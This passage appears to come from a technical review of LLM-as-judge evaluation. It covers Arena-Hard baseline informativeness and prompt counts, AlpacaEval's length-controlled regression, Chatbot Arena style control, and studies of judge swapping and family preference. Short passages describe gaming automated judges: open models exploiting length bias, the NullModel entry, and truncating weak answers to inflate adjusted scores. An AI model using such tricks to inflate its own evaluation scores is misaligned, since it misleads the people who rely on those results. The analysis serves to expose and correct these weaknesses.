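If verdicts were only wins and losses, a baseline could separate at most 52% of the pairs formed by the 21 other systems. This happens when 10 systems beat the baseline and 11 lose to it, which separates 110 of the 210 pairs. The reported rates can exceed 52% because they use all five of Arena-Hard's labels, so a slight loss and a clear loss count as different verdicts.

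This overstates how useful o3 was for the study's rankings, which ignored the strength of a preference. On the 500 or so prompts where o3 beat every other system, the verdicts could differ only in how badly each system lost. If only wins, ties and losses were counted, those prompts would not separate any systems, and o3's informativeness would be at most about 23%, even if the other 250 prompts split the systems as evenly as possible.

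The Bradley–Terry model gives a similar account of the upside-down U. If two systems differ slightly in strength, by Δ, and each beats the baseline with a probability close to p, the gap between their win rates is about

Δ × p(1 − p)

The gap is largest when p is one half and shrinks as p moves away from it. The random error shrinks too, but more slowly, in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), so the number of prompts needed to separate the two systems is proportional to 1 / (p(1 − p)).

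If one system would beat another 55% of the time, the two would score 52.5% and 47.5% against a baseline midway between them in strength. Against a baseline that wins 90% of the time, they would score 10.9% and 9.1%, and separating them would take 2.8 times as many prompts. If the baseline won 97% of the time, separating them would take almost nine times as many.

A stronger baseline can compress the differences between weaker models' Arena-Hard scores. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports scores on the hard prompts, with o3-mini as the baseline, of 86.8 for o3, 66.1 for o3-mini at its high reasoning setting and 14.3 for Athene-V2-Chat. If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, switching the baseline to o3 would lower o3-mini-high to about 23 and Athene-V2-Chat to about 2.5, reducing the gap between them from 52 points to about 20.

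Across the 22 baselines, informativeness accounts for 59% of the variation in agreement with the round robin. Leaving out o3 lowers this to 49%, so the relationship does not depend on o3 alone.

### How many prompts a baseline needs

To estimate how large a benchmark should be, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a sign test, which looks only at the informative prompts and asks whether one system did better on significantly more than half of them. If the better system truly has the better verdict on a share q of these prompts, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level is approximately

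n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5))²

For q = 55%, this gives the 617 prompts mentioned earlier. The evaluator then divides by the baseline's informativeness to get the total number of prompts:

| Better system's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3-mini as baseline | Total with o3 as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
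| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750 prompts, too few to detect a 55–45 split reliably with either baseline. However, the number of prompts needed falls quickly as the split widens. By the same formula, 750 prompts are enough to detect a split of about 56–44 with o3-mini as the baseline and 57–43 with o3.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test needs fewer prompts than the sign test because it gives more weight to larger differences. At 54% informativeness, Don-Yehiya and colleagues needed about 930 prompts to detect a 5-point edge in simulations with the Wilcoxon test, compared with 1,143 for the sign test.

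These totals are probably too low for neighbouring systems on a leaderboard. The calculation uses each baseline's average informativeness over all pairs, but two similar systems are likely to receive the same verdict more often than two very different ones. It also counts slight and clear losses as different verdicts. If they counted as the same, o3's informativeness of at most 23% would raise the total for a 55–45 split above 2,600.

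Gao and colleagues found that close pairs of models are harder to rank. With GPT-4o judging responses to AlpacaEval prompts, τ with the human ranking fell by about 0.25 when they counted only pairs within about 40 Chatbot Arena points of each other, roughly the gap between Qwen1.5-72B and GPT-4-0314.

### More prompts or more opponents

Adding prompts helped most baselines, but o3 remained a poor one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues drew random sets of 50 to 750 prompts and found that the average baseline's agreement with the human ranking rose with the number of prompts. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge and about 600 prompts, it was close to the round robin's agreement. Agreement with o3 as the baseline was still far lower with all 750 prompts.

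Sampling noise may explain this, since o3 leaves so few informative prompts. But the remaining disagreement could also be systematic, because non-transitive preferences can make two baselines produce different rankings however many prompts the evaluator uses, as the AlpacaEval results showed. The study does not separate the two explanations, and its sample-size calculation accounts only for noise.

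The round robin's average agreement with the human ranking was nearly the same with 50 prompts as with 750, although it varied more between small samples. A round robin of 22 models on 68 prompts takes about as many judgments as comparing 21 models with one baseline on all 750. For a leaderboard of this size, a small round robin could therefore be a viable alternative to a single baseline with about the same number of judgments.

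Gao and colleagues instead found that, for a fixed number of judgments, results agreed better with Chatbot Arena when they used more prompts with fewer comparisons on each. They spread their comparisons over randomly drawn pairs, so the result does not favour a single baseline but suggests covering many prompts while varying the opponents.

Using several baselines is another compromise between a single baseline and a full round robin. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, rankings from one randomly chosen baseline had an average τ of about 0.92 with the round-robin ranking, and adding more baselines raised the average and reduced the variation. Using a random model instead of o3 as the single baseline improved agreement by about 0.10 without requiring more comparisons.

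### Does the baseline matter as much as the judge?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that choosing a baseline affects a ranking about as much as choosing a judge, and often more. They measured both effects by agreement with the human ranking. Across the five judges, τ between the round robin and the human ranking ranged from .333 to .514, a difference of .181 (misprinted in the paper as "1.81"). The difference between the best and worst baseline ranged from .181 to .305, depending on the judge, according to their summary table.

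The paper's detailed results give somewhat different figures. For DeepSeek-V3, the summary table has the best and worst baselines at .562 and .371, whereas the list of all 22 baselines has them at .581 and .324. The table below uses the full lists:

| Judge | Round robin | Best baseline | o3 as baseline | Best minus worst | Best minus worst, without o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | .495 | .581 | .324 | .257 | .200 |
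| GPT-OSS 120B | .514 | .590 | .305 | .285 | .161 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | .419 | .495 | .200 | .295 | .171 |
| Qwen3 235B | .429 | .505 | .295 | .210 | .153 |
| Qwen3 8B | .333 | .419 | .257 | .162 | .133 |

The differences between baselines are then .162 to .295, which still supports the claim that the two effects are similar in size. The figures for agreement with the round robin are inconsistent in the same way. The summary table implies that the worst baseline reversed 18 to 27 of the 231 pairs, depending on the judge, but the full lists imply 21 to 39.

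The claim that the baseline often matters more than the judge is weaker. The best and worst of 22 baselines will tend to be further apart than the best and worst of five judges because there are more of them. o3 also accounts for much of the gap between baselines. Without it, the difference is smaller than .181 for four of the five judges. But the range for judges depends on Qwen3 8B, which the researchers included as a small, cheap alternative. The other four judges differ by only .095.

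Standard deviations are less sensitive to extreme cases. The standard deviation of agreement with the human ranking is between .042 and .066 across baselines, depending on the judge, and about .07 across the five judges' round robins. By this measure the judge matters slightly more than the baseline, though five judges are too few to settle the question.

A good choice of judge or baseline did not make up for a poor choice of the other. With o3-mini as the baseline, τ with the human ranking ranged from .352 with Qwen3 8B as the judge to .543 with GPT-OSS 120B.

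### Modest agreement with human voters

No baseline came close to the human ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, even the best one, Qwen3 32B, ordered 44 of 210 model pairs differently from the human voters. The round robin, which uses the full set of comparisons, reversed 53 pairs, and several single baselines agreed with the voters better than it did. Some may have done so by chance, since the best of 22 results is likely to have benefited from luck.

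Agreement was much higher in Gao and colleagues' study, with τ often around .8 for strong judges. Their pool ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to Vicuna-33B, and models that far apart in quality are easier to rank. The models in the newer study were probably closer together. The two rankings may also partly measure different things, because Arena-Hard v2.0 consists of difficult technical questions and creative writing tasks, while visitors to Chatbot Arena ask whatever they like.

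Which baselines do best also depends on whether agreement is measured against the round robin or the human ranking. Qwen3 235B was the third-worst baseline by agreement with DeepSeek-V3's round robin but the second-best by agreement with the human ranking. Across the 21 baselines other than o3, the correlation between the two kinds of agreement is only 0.08. The evidence for avoiding o3 is strong by either standard, but the fine ordering of the other baselines mostly shows how well each reproduces the judge's preferences.

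### Choosing a baseline for a particular pool

Arena-Hard v2.0's baseline for hard prompts, o3-mini, was among the better choices. It had the highest informativeness under DeepSeek-V3. Under four of the judges, it reversed the round-robin order of between four and nine model pairs, but under GPT-OSS 20B it reversed 17, and 14 other baselines did better. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* lists results for about two dozen models, and o3-mini ranks 12th among them on the hard prompts.

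For creative writing, the benchmark's baseline is Gemini 2.0 Flash, which ranks only 19th in the same source's creative writing results. o3 scores 92.4 against it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not test Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its rank suggests that it separates the strongest models less well than o3-mini does on the hard prompts.

Whether a baseline is middling depends on the systems being ranked. The leading models of late 2026 would probably beat o3-mini, which dates from January 2025, on most prompts. An evaluator comparing those models would need a much stronger baseline, and o3 might by then be a middling or weak one. Keeping the same baseline for years makes scores comparable over time but gradually reduces the benchmark's ability to separate new models.

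A small trial can show whether a baseline suits the models being ranked. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated the informativeness of all 22 baselines from only 10 prompts and a random subset of the models. With eight or more models, the estimates correlated at 0.91 or higher with those from the full benchmark, and the strongest and weakest models were consistently among the three least informative baselines. Testing one candidate against eight models on 10 prompts takes 80 judgments. The trial is better at ruling out bad baselines than at choosing among good ones, most of which had an informativeness between 56% and 61%.

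### When to use no outside baseline

Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using an outside baseline when the evaluator does not need a full ranking. If a new training method modifies an existing one, the natural comparison is between the two, and the evaluator can also compare any variants directly with the new method. The resulting win rates don't depend on a third system, but they don't support conclusions about pairs the judge never compared.

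With up to three systems, they recommend comparing every pair. For three systems, this takes three judgments per prompt, the same as comparing each system with an outside baseline. For four systems, it takes six instead of four. If only some pairs matter, such as a new method against its predecessor and a cheaper version against the new method, they suggest comparing just those and reporting their win rates.

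They accept a single baseline for a leaderboard that must rank many systems. They recommend checking similar leaderboards to avoid choosing one of the strongest or weakest models, testing the candidate baseline on a small sample, and publishing the baseline's informativeness with the results.

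## Adjusting for answer length on AlpacaEval

The choice of baseline also sets the length that other systems' answers are compared with. AlpacaEval's baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, writes about 360 words per answer, and a system can gain or lose many points against it just by writing more or less. The length-controlled win rate is meant to remove this effect by estimating how often a system would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

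### Why long answers win

Answer length predicts human preference fairly well. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority of AlpacaEval's human annotators 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single human annotator and 69.2% for the original GPT-4 judge.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) suggests that language models may learn to prefer longer answers from human choices. In 14 datasets of human choices, the preferred answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. Ten reward models, which score answers during training, gave average scores of 1.2 to concise answers from GPT-4 Turbo, 3.2 to its ordinary answers and 4.1 to its detailed ones.

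A raw win rate doesn't show whether a long answer won because it contained more or because the judge favored long answers. AlpacaEval's developers at first did not adjust for length, since people also tended to prefer longer answers. But *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) reports that systems on the leaderboard could exploit the judge's bias in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

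### How the adjustment works

Dubois and colleagues use a logistic regression, which extends the Bradley–Terry model with terms for length and prompt difficulty. The predicted chance that system m beats baseline b on prompt x is

1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The difference θ_m − θ_b is the system's general strength relative to the baseline. In the length term, d is how much longer the system's answer is than the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of d across prompts. The function tanh levels off at 1, so extra length matters less and less. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference in this comparison. In the last term, γ_x reflects how difficult prompt x is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b measures how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

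The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty γ_x of each prompt once, from all the systems on the leaderboard.
2. For each system separately, find the strength, length and difficulty coefficients that best predict the judge's preferences on the 805 prompts.
3. Set the length term to zero, predict the system's chance of winning each prompt, and average these chances.

Step 2 treats each system separately, so adding a new one doesn't change the existing scores. The final score is an average of predictions, not a corrected count of wins.

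Suppose a system has a strength of −0.4 relative to the baseline, φ is 1, and s is 600 characters. Two of its prompts might look like this:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Difficulty term | +0.60 | −0.60 |
| Extra length | 600 characters | 1,200 characters |
| Length term | tanh(1) = 0.76 | tanh(2) = 0.96 |
| Chance of winning, with length term | 72% | 49% |
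| Chance of winning, length term set to zero | 55% | 27% |

Over these two prompts, the predicted win rate is 61% with the length term and 41% without it, so the system beats the baseline only because its answers are longer.

When the baseline is compared with itself, strength, response to difficulty and answer length are the same on both sides. All three terms are therefore zero, and the predicted chance of winning is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. Swapping the system and the baseline reverses the sign of every term, so their win rates always add up to 100%. Dividing a win rate by answer length would not generally preserve either property.

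### Asking for shorter or longer answers

Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by prompting six models in three ways: with the standard prompt, with a request to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, and with a request for as much detail as possible.

| Model | Concise: raw / adjusted | Standard: raw / adjusted | Detailed: raw / adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.3 / 51.6 |
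| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 23.0 | 18.3 / 23.7 | 24.6 / 23.2 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 9.4 / 21.6 | 15.8 / 30.2 | 23.2 / 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 18.2 | 15.7 / 25.3 | 24.4 / 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 / 15.8 | 9.2 / 19.3 | 12.8 / 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 / 4.5 | 2.6 / 5.9 | 2.9 / 6.8 |

The adjustment cut the range of GPT-4 Turbo's scores from 41.4 points to 9.7. Relative to each model's average score, the variation fell from about 25% to 10%. But GPT-4-0613's range shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 points, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew from 5.4 to 6.2 because the adjustment roughly doubled its scores. Some variation should remain, since a model that tries to be brief may leave out something useful.

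The adjustment also raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. (AlpacaEval's PyPI page gives the unadjusted correlation as 0.93.) A resampling test of the increase gave a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. Chatbot Arena did not yet adjust its votes for length, so the increase suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured long answers more than the human voters did.

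The 0.98 figure also depends on including a wide range of models. For 20 leading models, Li and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.908 between the length-controlled scores and Chatbot Arena.

### Which models moved most

Dubois and colleagues published the rank changes for the top 15 and bottom five of more than 120 systems, as of March 2024. These are the largest moves in each direction, with each system's average answer length in characters. The baseline's average was 2,049.

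| Model | Length | Raw score | Length-controlled score | Places gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0613 | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | +20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 | +10 |
| Claude 2 | 1,069 | 17.2 | 28.2 | +9 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | −8 |
| Guanaco-13B | 1,774 | 3.5 | 3.0 | −12 |

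Guanaco-13B lost only half a point but fell 12 places, because scores at the bottom of the leaderboard are close together. Proprietary models mostly rose, since they tended to write shorter answers. Open models trained on preference data lost the most, which fits Dubois and colleagues' suspicion that open models had exploited the judge's bias.

Adjusting for length also changed the order of the leading models. In a July 2024 snapshot on Klu's page, 11 of the 45 pairs among the top ten models by adjusted score are in the opposite order by raw score. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo lost to the baseline on raw score (46.1%) but beat it after adjustment (55.0%). Yi-Large Preview ranked first by raw score and third by adjusted score.

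### From length to formatting

Chatbot Arena applies the same idea to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a method called style control, which adds four differences between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry model: their length in tokens and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each difference is relative to the two answers' total, as in

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

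By this measure, answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ much more in length than answers of 500 and 520. Style control also uses one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate coefficient, φ, for each model.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with many lists also tend to be long.

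The next table shows some of the largest changes on the overall leaderboard, where several models can share a rank:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024 preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
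| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On average, length affected votes more than formatting did, but controlling for formatting changed some models' ranks more. Claude 3 Opus rose eight places when LMSYS controlled only for formatting and two when LMSYS controlled only for length. With both controls on hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th.

Arena-Hard applies the same method to a model judge's verdicts. In the November 2024 leaderboards of LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, style control lowered o1-mini's score from 92.0 to 79.3 and moved it from first place to fourth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took first place, although its score rose only from 85.2 to 86.4. Among the 68 models on both leaderboards, InternLM2-20B fell the most, by 12 places, while Claude 2.1 and a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo each rose nine. InternLM2-20B's answers averaged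 667 tokens, more than twice the average of the two that rose nine places.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the list of controls to the number of emojis and the emotional tone of an answer. LMArena acknowledges that a positive tone may accompany better answers, in which case controlling for tone could also remove a real difference in quality.

### Can the adjustment remove real quality?

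Hu and colleagues make a similar objection to controlling for length. They divide an answer's quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer. Desirability doesn't depend on length, but information mass usually grows with it, so a longer answer may deserve to win.

Experiments with GPT-4 Turbo as judge suggest that it did not reward length alone. An answer repeated three times had a win rate below 50% against the original. An answer padded with broad, unrelated details also had a win rate well below 50%.

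Hu and colleagues then compared the judge's scores with votes from 25 technology professionals and researchers. GPT-4 Turbo wrote new answers under three instructions, and both the judge and the human voters compared these with its ordinary answers. The last column gives the human result when the baseline's answers were of similar length:

| Instruction | Human voters | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | Human voters, similar lengths |
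|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

Hu and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5-72B. Across all nine comparisons with the ordinary baseline, the raw score differed from the human result by an average of 3.9 points and the length-controlled score by 13.6. They conclude that adjusting for length after judging is unreliable.

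However, the voters judged the answers as written, while the adjusted score estimates the win rate if the answers were equally long, so a gap between the two is not necessarily an error. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the evaluator wants an equal-length comparison.

The votes on answers of similar length are a fairer test. To match lengths, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write baseline answers in five ranges, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and compared each tested answer with one from the same range. The adjusted score was then closer to the human result than the raw score was for all three instructions given to GPT-4 Turbo. But it was far too high for concise answers from the other two models. The adjusted score was 25.7% for Llama and 31.0% for Qwen, while people preferred their answers to similarly short ones only 7.2% and 8.6% of the time.

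Matching answer lengths before judging worked better in this study. With matched answers, the judge's raw win rate was within 1.2 points of the human win rate in all nine comparisons. But the method needs several sets of baseline answers, and forcing an answer into a given length may change its quality.

Someone choosing a chatbot whose answers people will read as they come has reason to use the raw score, provided length affects the judge's preferences about as much as it affects those readers'. A developer who can easily ask for shorter or longer answers has more reason to use the adjusted score. Even then, the regression may overcorrect by attributing some of the improvement in quality to length. LMSYS gives the example of a model that writes out its reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

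### What the estimate assumes

An adjusted score is most reliable when a system's answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the baseline's. If its answers are nearly always much longer, the tanh term stays close to 1, and the regression can hardly separate the effect of length from the system's general strength. The score then depends mostly on the assumed formula.

Hu and colleagues' five sets of answers show how the adjustment behaves as length increases. GPT-4 Turbo wrote all of them, and the judge compared each set with the ordinary baseline:

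| Average length in words | Raw score | Length-controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

At 355 words, close to the baseline's average, the adjustment changed almost nothing. Up to about 700 words, it reduced the range of scores from 50 points to about 10. At 913 words, the adjusted score dropped by 18 points, although the raw score dropped by only four. The longest answers may have been worse, but the size of the drop suggests the formula overcorrected.

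The baseline's length also matters. Only the difference in length enters the formula, so the adjustment assumes that lengthening a system's answers to match the baseline's has the same effect as shortening the baseline's to match the system's. A system that writes excellent short answers and rambling long ones would break this assumption. If the baseline wrote 100 words per answer, the adjusted score would estimate the system's win rate with 100-word answers, and the ranking could differ.

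Dubois and colleagues also use the fitted strengths to predict the leaderboard for any other baseline without running the judge again. These predictions rely on the same assumption about length. They also assume that a few numbers per system capture the judge's preferences, which is doubtful because Xu and colleagues found non-transitive preferences on the same benchmark.

A developer could also exploit the adjustment by cutting a system's weaker answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes their losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw score was 3.7, but the adjusted score was 25.9. Adding a penalty for large values of φ lowered the adjusted score to 12.2, which is still far too high.

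### Do newer judges still favour length?

Recent results disagree. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for 21 judges on MT-Bench. The largest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5.4's was 0.0018. These values are surprisingly low, because even an unbiased judge should show some positive correlation if longer answers are often better. The test also used only one set of judging instructions.

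A more direct test is to lengthen an answer without improving it. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (2026, not the paper by Shi and colleagues with the same main title) did this with five judges. Two Gemini models and a Llama model favoured the padded answers, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44. Claude slightly favoured the shorter answers (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was a truncated version of a complete one, all five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

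The two studies can both be right, because a correlation across ordinary answers mixes the effects of length and quality. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) separates these effects another way, for judges that read both images and text. It compares a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer with its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second has a length bias of 20 points.

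If the judge ignores length, φ should be close to zero and the adjustment should change scores little. If the judge prefers short answers, φ would be negative, and the adjustment would raise the scores of systems that write long answers. An evaluator who changes the judge therefore needs to refit the regression.

AlpacaEval's leaderboard offers little evidence on whether the adjustment still helps with current models. Klu reports that the leaderboard's last update was in December 2024. By then, each of four of the five leading non-adversarial community entries had raw and adjusted scores within about three points of each other. The highest adjusted score, 86.5%, belonged to NullModel, an entry built to show that the benchmark could be gamed. Length control does not prevent that kind of manipulation.

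Removing a length bias does not make a judge's preferences a good measure of everything else. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

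## Changing the judge: five models on the same 4,000 battles

Length control corrects one bias of one judge, and another judge may have different biases. Evaluators without human votes often check a result by repeating the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how reliable that check is. Five judges compared the answers from 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles on which visitors had already voted. Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the judges' verdicts.

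### One set of battles, five rankings

The votes were cast from April to July 2025. Han and Kim kept single-turn battles in which the visitor had picked a winner, and selected nine systems that had often faced one another. These battles covered 33 of the 36 possible pairs, with about 120 battles per pair. The judges saw both answers without the systems' names, and Han and Kim applied MT-Bench's two-order rule.

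| Judge | Agreement with votes (κ) | Decided verdicts matching the vote | Ties | Same result in both orders | τ with human ranking | Pairs reversed, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 70% | 14.9% | 85.8% | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 69% | 17.5% | 83.0% | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 64% | 13.3% | 87.6% | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 63% | 11.6% | 89.4% | 0.667 | 6 |
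| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 54% | 22.1% | 78.5% | 0.167 | 15 |

Cohen's κ is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Every voter in this sample picked a winner, so each tie a judge declared lowered its κ. The percentages of decided verdicts leave those ties out. They are estimated from κ and the tie rate, assuming voters chose the left and right answers about equally often.

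Han and Kim had predicted that the judges would disagree with many individual votes but still rank the systems much as the voters did, with a median τ above 0.8. The median was 0.667, or 0.778 without GPT-6 Luna. A judge's consistency between the two orders was a poor guide to how closely its ranking matched the voters'. Opus was the most consistent judge and declared the fewest ties, yet it reversed three times as many pairs as Haiku, a smaller and older model from the same company.

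With only nine systems, τ alone can't show whether a judge's disagreements are systematic. For all five judges, τ was within the range that Han and Kim obtained when they scattered the same number of disagreements at random. With 120 battles, a win rate must be about nine points from an even split to be statistically significant, and 10 of the 33 pairs did not reach that threshold. The human ranking is therefore uncertain too, and Haiku's two reversals could be errors in it.

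### Forty-eight judge configurations

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, found closer agreement. It ranked 63 systems by their answers to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard v0.1, using eight reward models and ten general language models as judges. Each language model judged in four ways: a score out of 100, a label from "very bad" to "very good", the probability of answering "yes" when asked if the response was good, and a comparison with GPT-4-0314's answer.

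In *JuStRank*, the ten best judges had a τ of .78 to .83 with Chatbot Arena's ranking on hard English prompts, so they ordered between 8.5% and 11% of pairs differently from the voters. In Han and Kim's study, Haiku and Flash-Lite ordered 6% of pairs differently, Opus and Sonnet 17%, and Luna 42%. But the *JuStRank* figures are for each model's best prompt format and way of combining scores, chosen after the results were known. Its pool of 63 systems probably also contained more lopsided pairs, which are easier to order.

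The prompt format mattered nearly as much as the judge model. Asking the judge for a score or a label generally gave better rankings than asking it to compare each answer with the baseline's, although GPT-4o did best with comparisons. A judge's accuracy on single pairs did not reliably predict how well it ranked systems. Some reward models with 8 billion parameters ranked systems about as well as much larger language models.

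### How judge errors reverse a ranking

Gera and colleagues attribute this gap to how a judge's errors are distributed across systems. A judge that makes many errors can still rank systems correctly if the errors affect all of them equally, but even a few errors can produce a wrong ranking if they favour one system.

Suppose system A truly beats the baseline on 52% of prompts and system B on 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time, whichever system it is judging and whichever answer is better. A keeps 80% of its true wins and gains 20% of its true losses:

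A's score = 0.8 × 52 + 0.2 × 48 = 51.2

B's score = 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 50 = 50

At 80% accuracy, the judge shrinks A's lead from 2 points to 1.2, but A stays ahead. A judge with accuracy a multiplies every gap by 2a − 1, so the number of prompts needed to detect the gap grows with 1/(2a − 1)². The evaluator therefore needs about 2.8 times as many prompts at 80% accuracy, but with enough prompts the order will still be right.

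Now suppose the judge also favours B's style, which adds three points to B's score. B then leads by 53 to 51.2, and adding prompts only makes the wrong order look more certain. Any bonus above 1.2 points would reverse the ranking. Changing three verdicts in 100 would barely affect the judge's accuracy, so a test on single pairs could easily miss this bias.

A judge that prefers no style can have the same effect if it is more accurate for some models than for others. If A truly wins 60% of prompts and the judge is right on 80% of them, A scores 56. If B truly wins 58% and the judge is right on 90%, B scores 56.4.

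*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves a more general version for scores with two levels, such as right and wrong: if a judge behaves in the same way towards every system, its scores are enough to recover the ranking. The result fails with three or more levels, such as win, tie and loss. In the earlier tie-scoring example, Y had 4 ties and Z had 55, and Y led by 60 to 57.5 with half credit. A judge that turns a fifth of each system's ties into wins treats both systems alike, but it raises Y's score to 60.4 and Z's to 63 because Z had more ties to convert.

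Han and Kim's data also show that more verdicts do not always help. They measured how many battles each judge needed for 95% of random samples to favour the same system as the full set of human votes. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs with a human win rate at least 10 points from an even split. Human voting needed 50 or more votes on eight pairs, so a verdict from either of these judges was less noisy than a single human vote. Sonnet, Opus and Luna did not reach the 95% threshold on 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively, even with samples of up to 100 verdicts.

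### Which companies' systems each judge favoured

Han and Kim looked for uneven errors by comparing each judge's scores with the voters' scores for systems from five companies. The differences are in percentage points, and a positive number means the judge scored a company's systems higher than voters did.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
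| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

Most of these differences are larger than the three-point bonus in the example. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured systems from their own company. Haiku marked down other Claude models, and Luna strongly favoured Claude models over OpenAI's.

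Flash-Lite had the strongest preference for its own company's systems, yet tied for the highest τ. Voters had ranked Google's and OpenAI's systems in the top four places and Anthropic's in the bottom three. Flash-Lite favoured the systems that were ahead, which mostly widened gaps without changing the order. Luna favoured the systems at the bottom. Opus and Sonnet did the same less strongly, and moved Claude Opus 4 from seventh to fourth. In another pool of systems, Flash-Lite's bias might distort the ranking more.

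### Measuring self-preference and family preference

None of the five judges had written any of the answers, so these results concern family preference (a judge's tendency to favour answers from related models) rather than self-preference (its tendency to favour its own answers). Both are hard to measure because the answers a judge favours may be better.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this error can be. Judges from four families of open models compared answers from the same families on 194 prompts, with different models judging and answering. An obvious measure of bias is how much more a judge supports its own family than the others, but this mostly tracked how strong each family's answers were. It made Qwen look heavily biased, with a difference of 16 points, and Yi look unbiased, at −0.4.

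The better comparison keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge. Each percentage below is a family's average score, with ties worth half:

| Family | Score from its own judge | Average score its judge gave other families | Average score from the other judges | Family preference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
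| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
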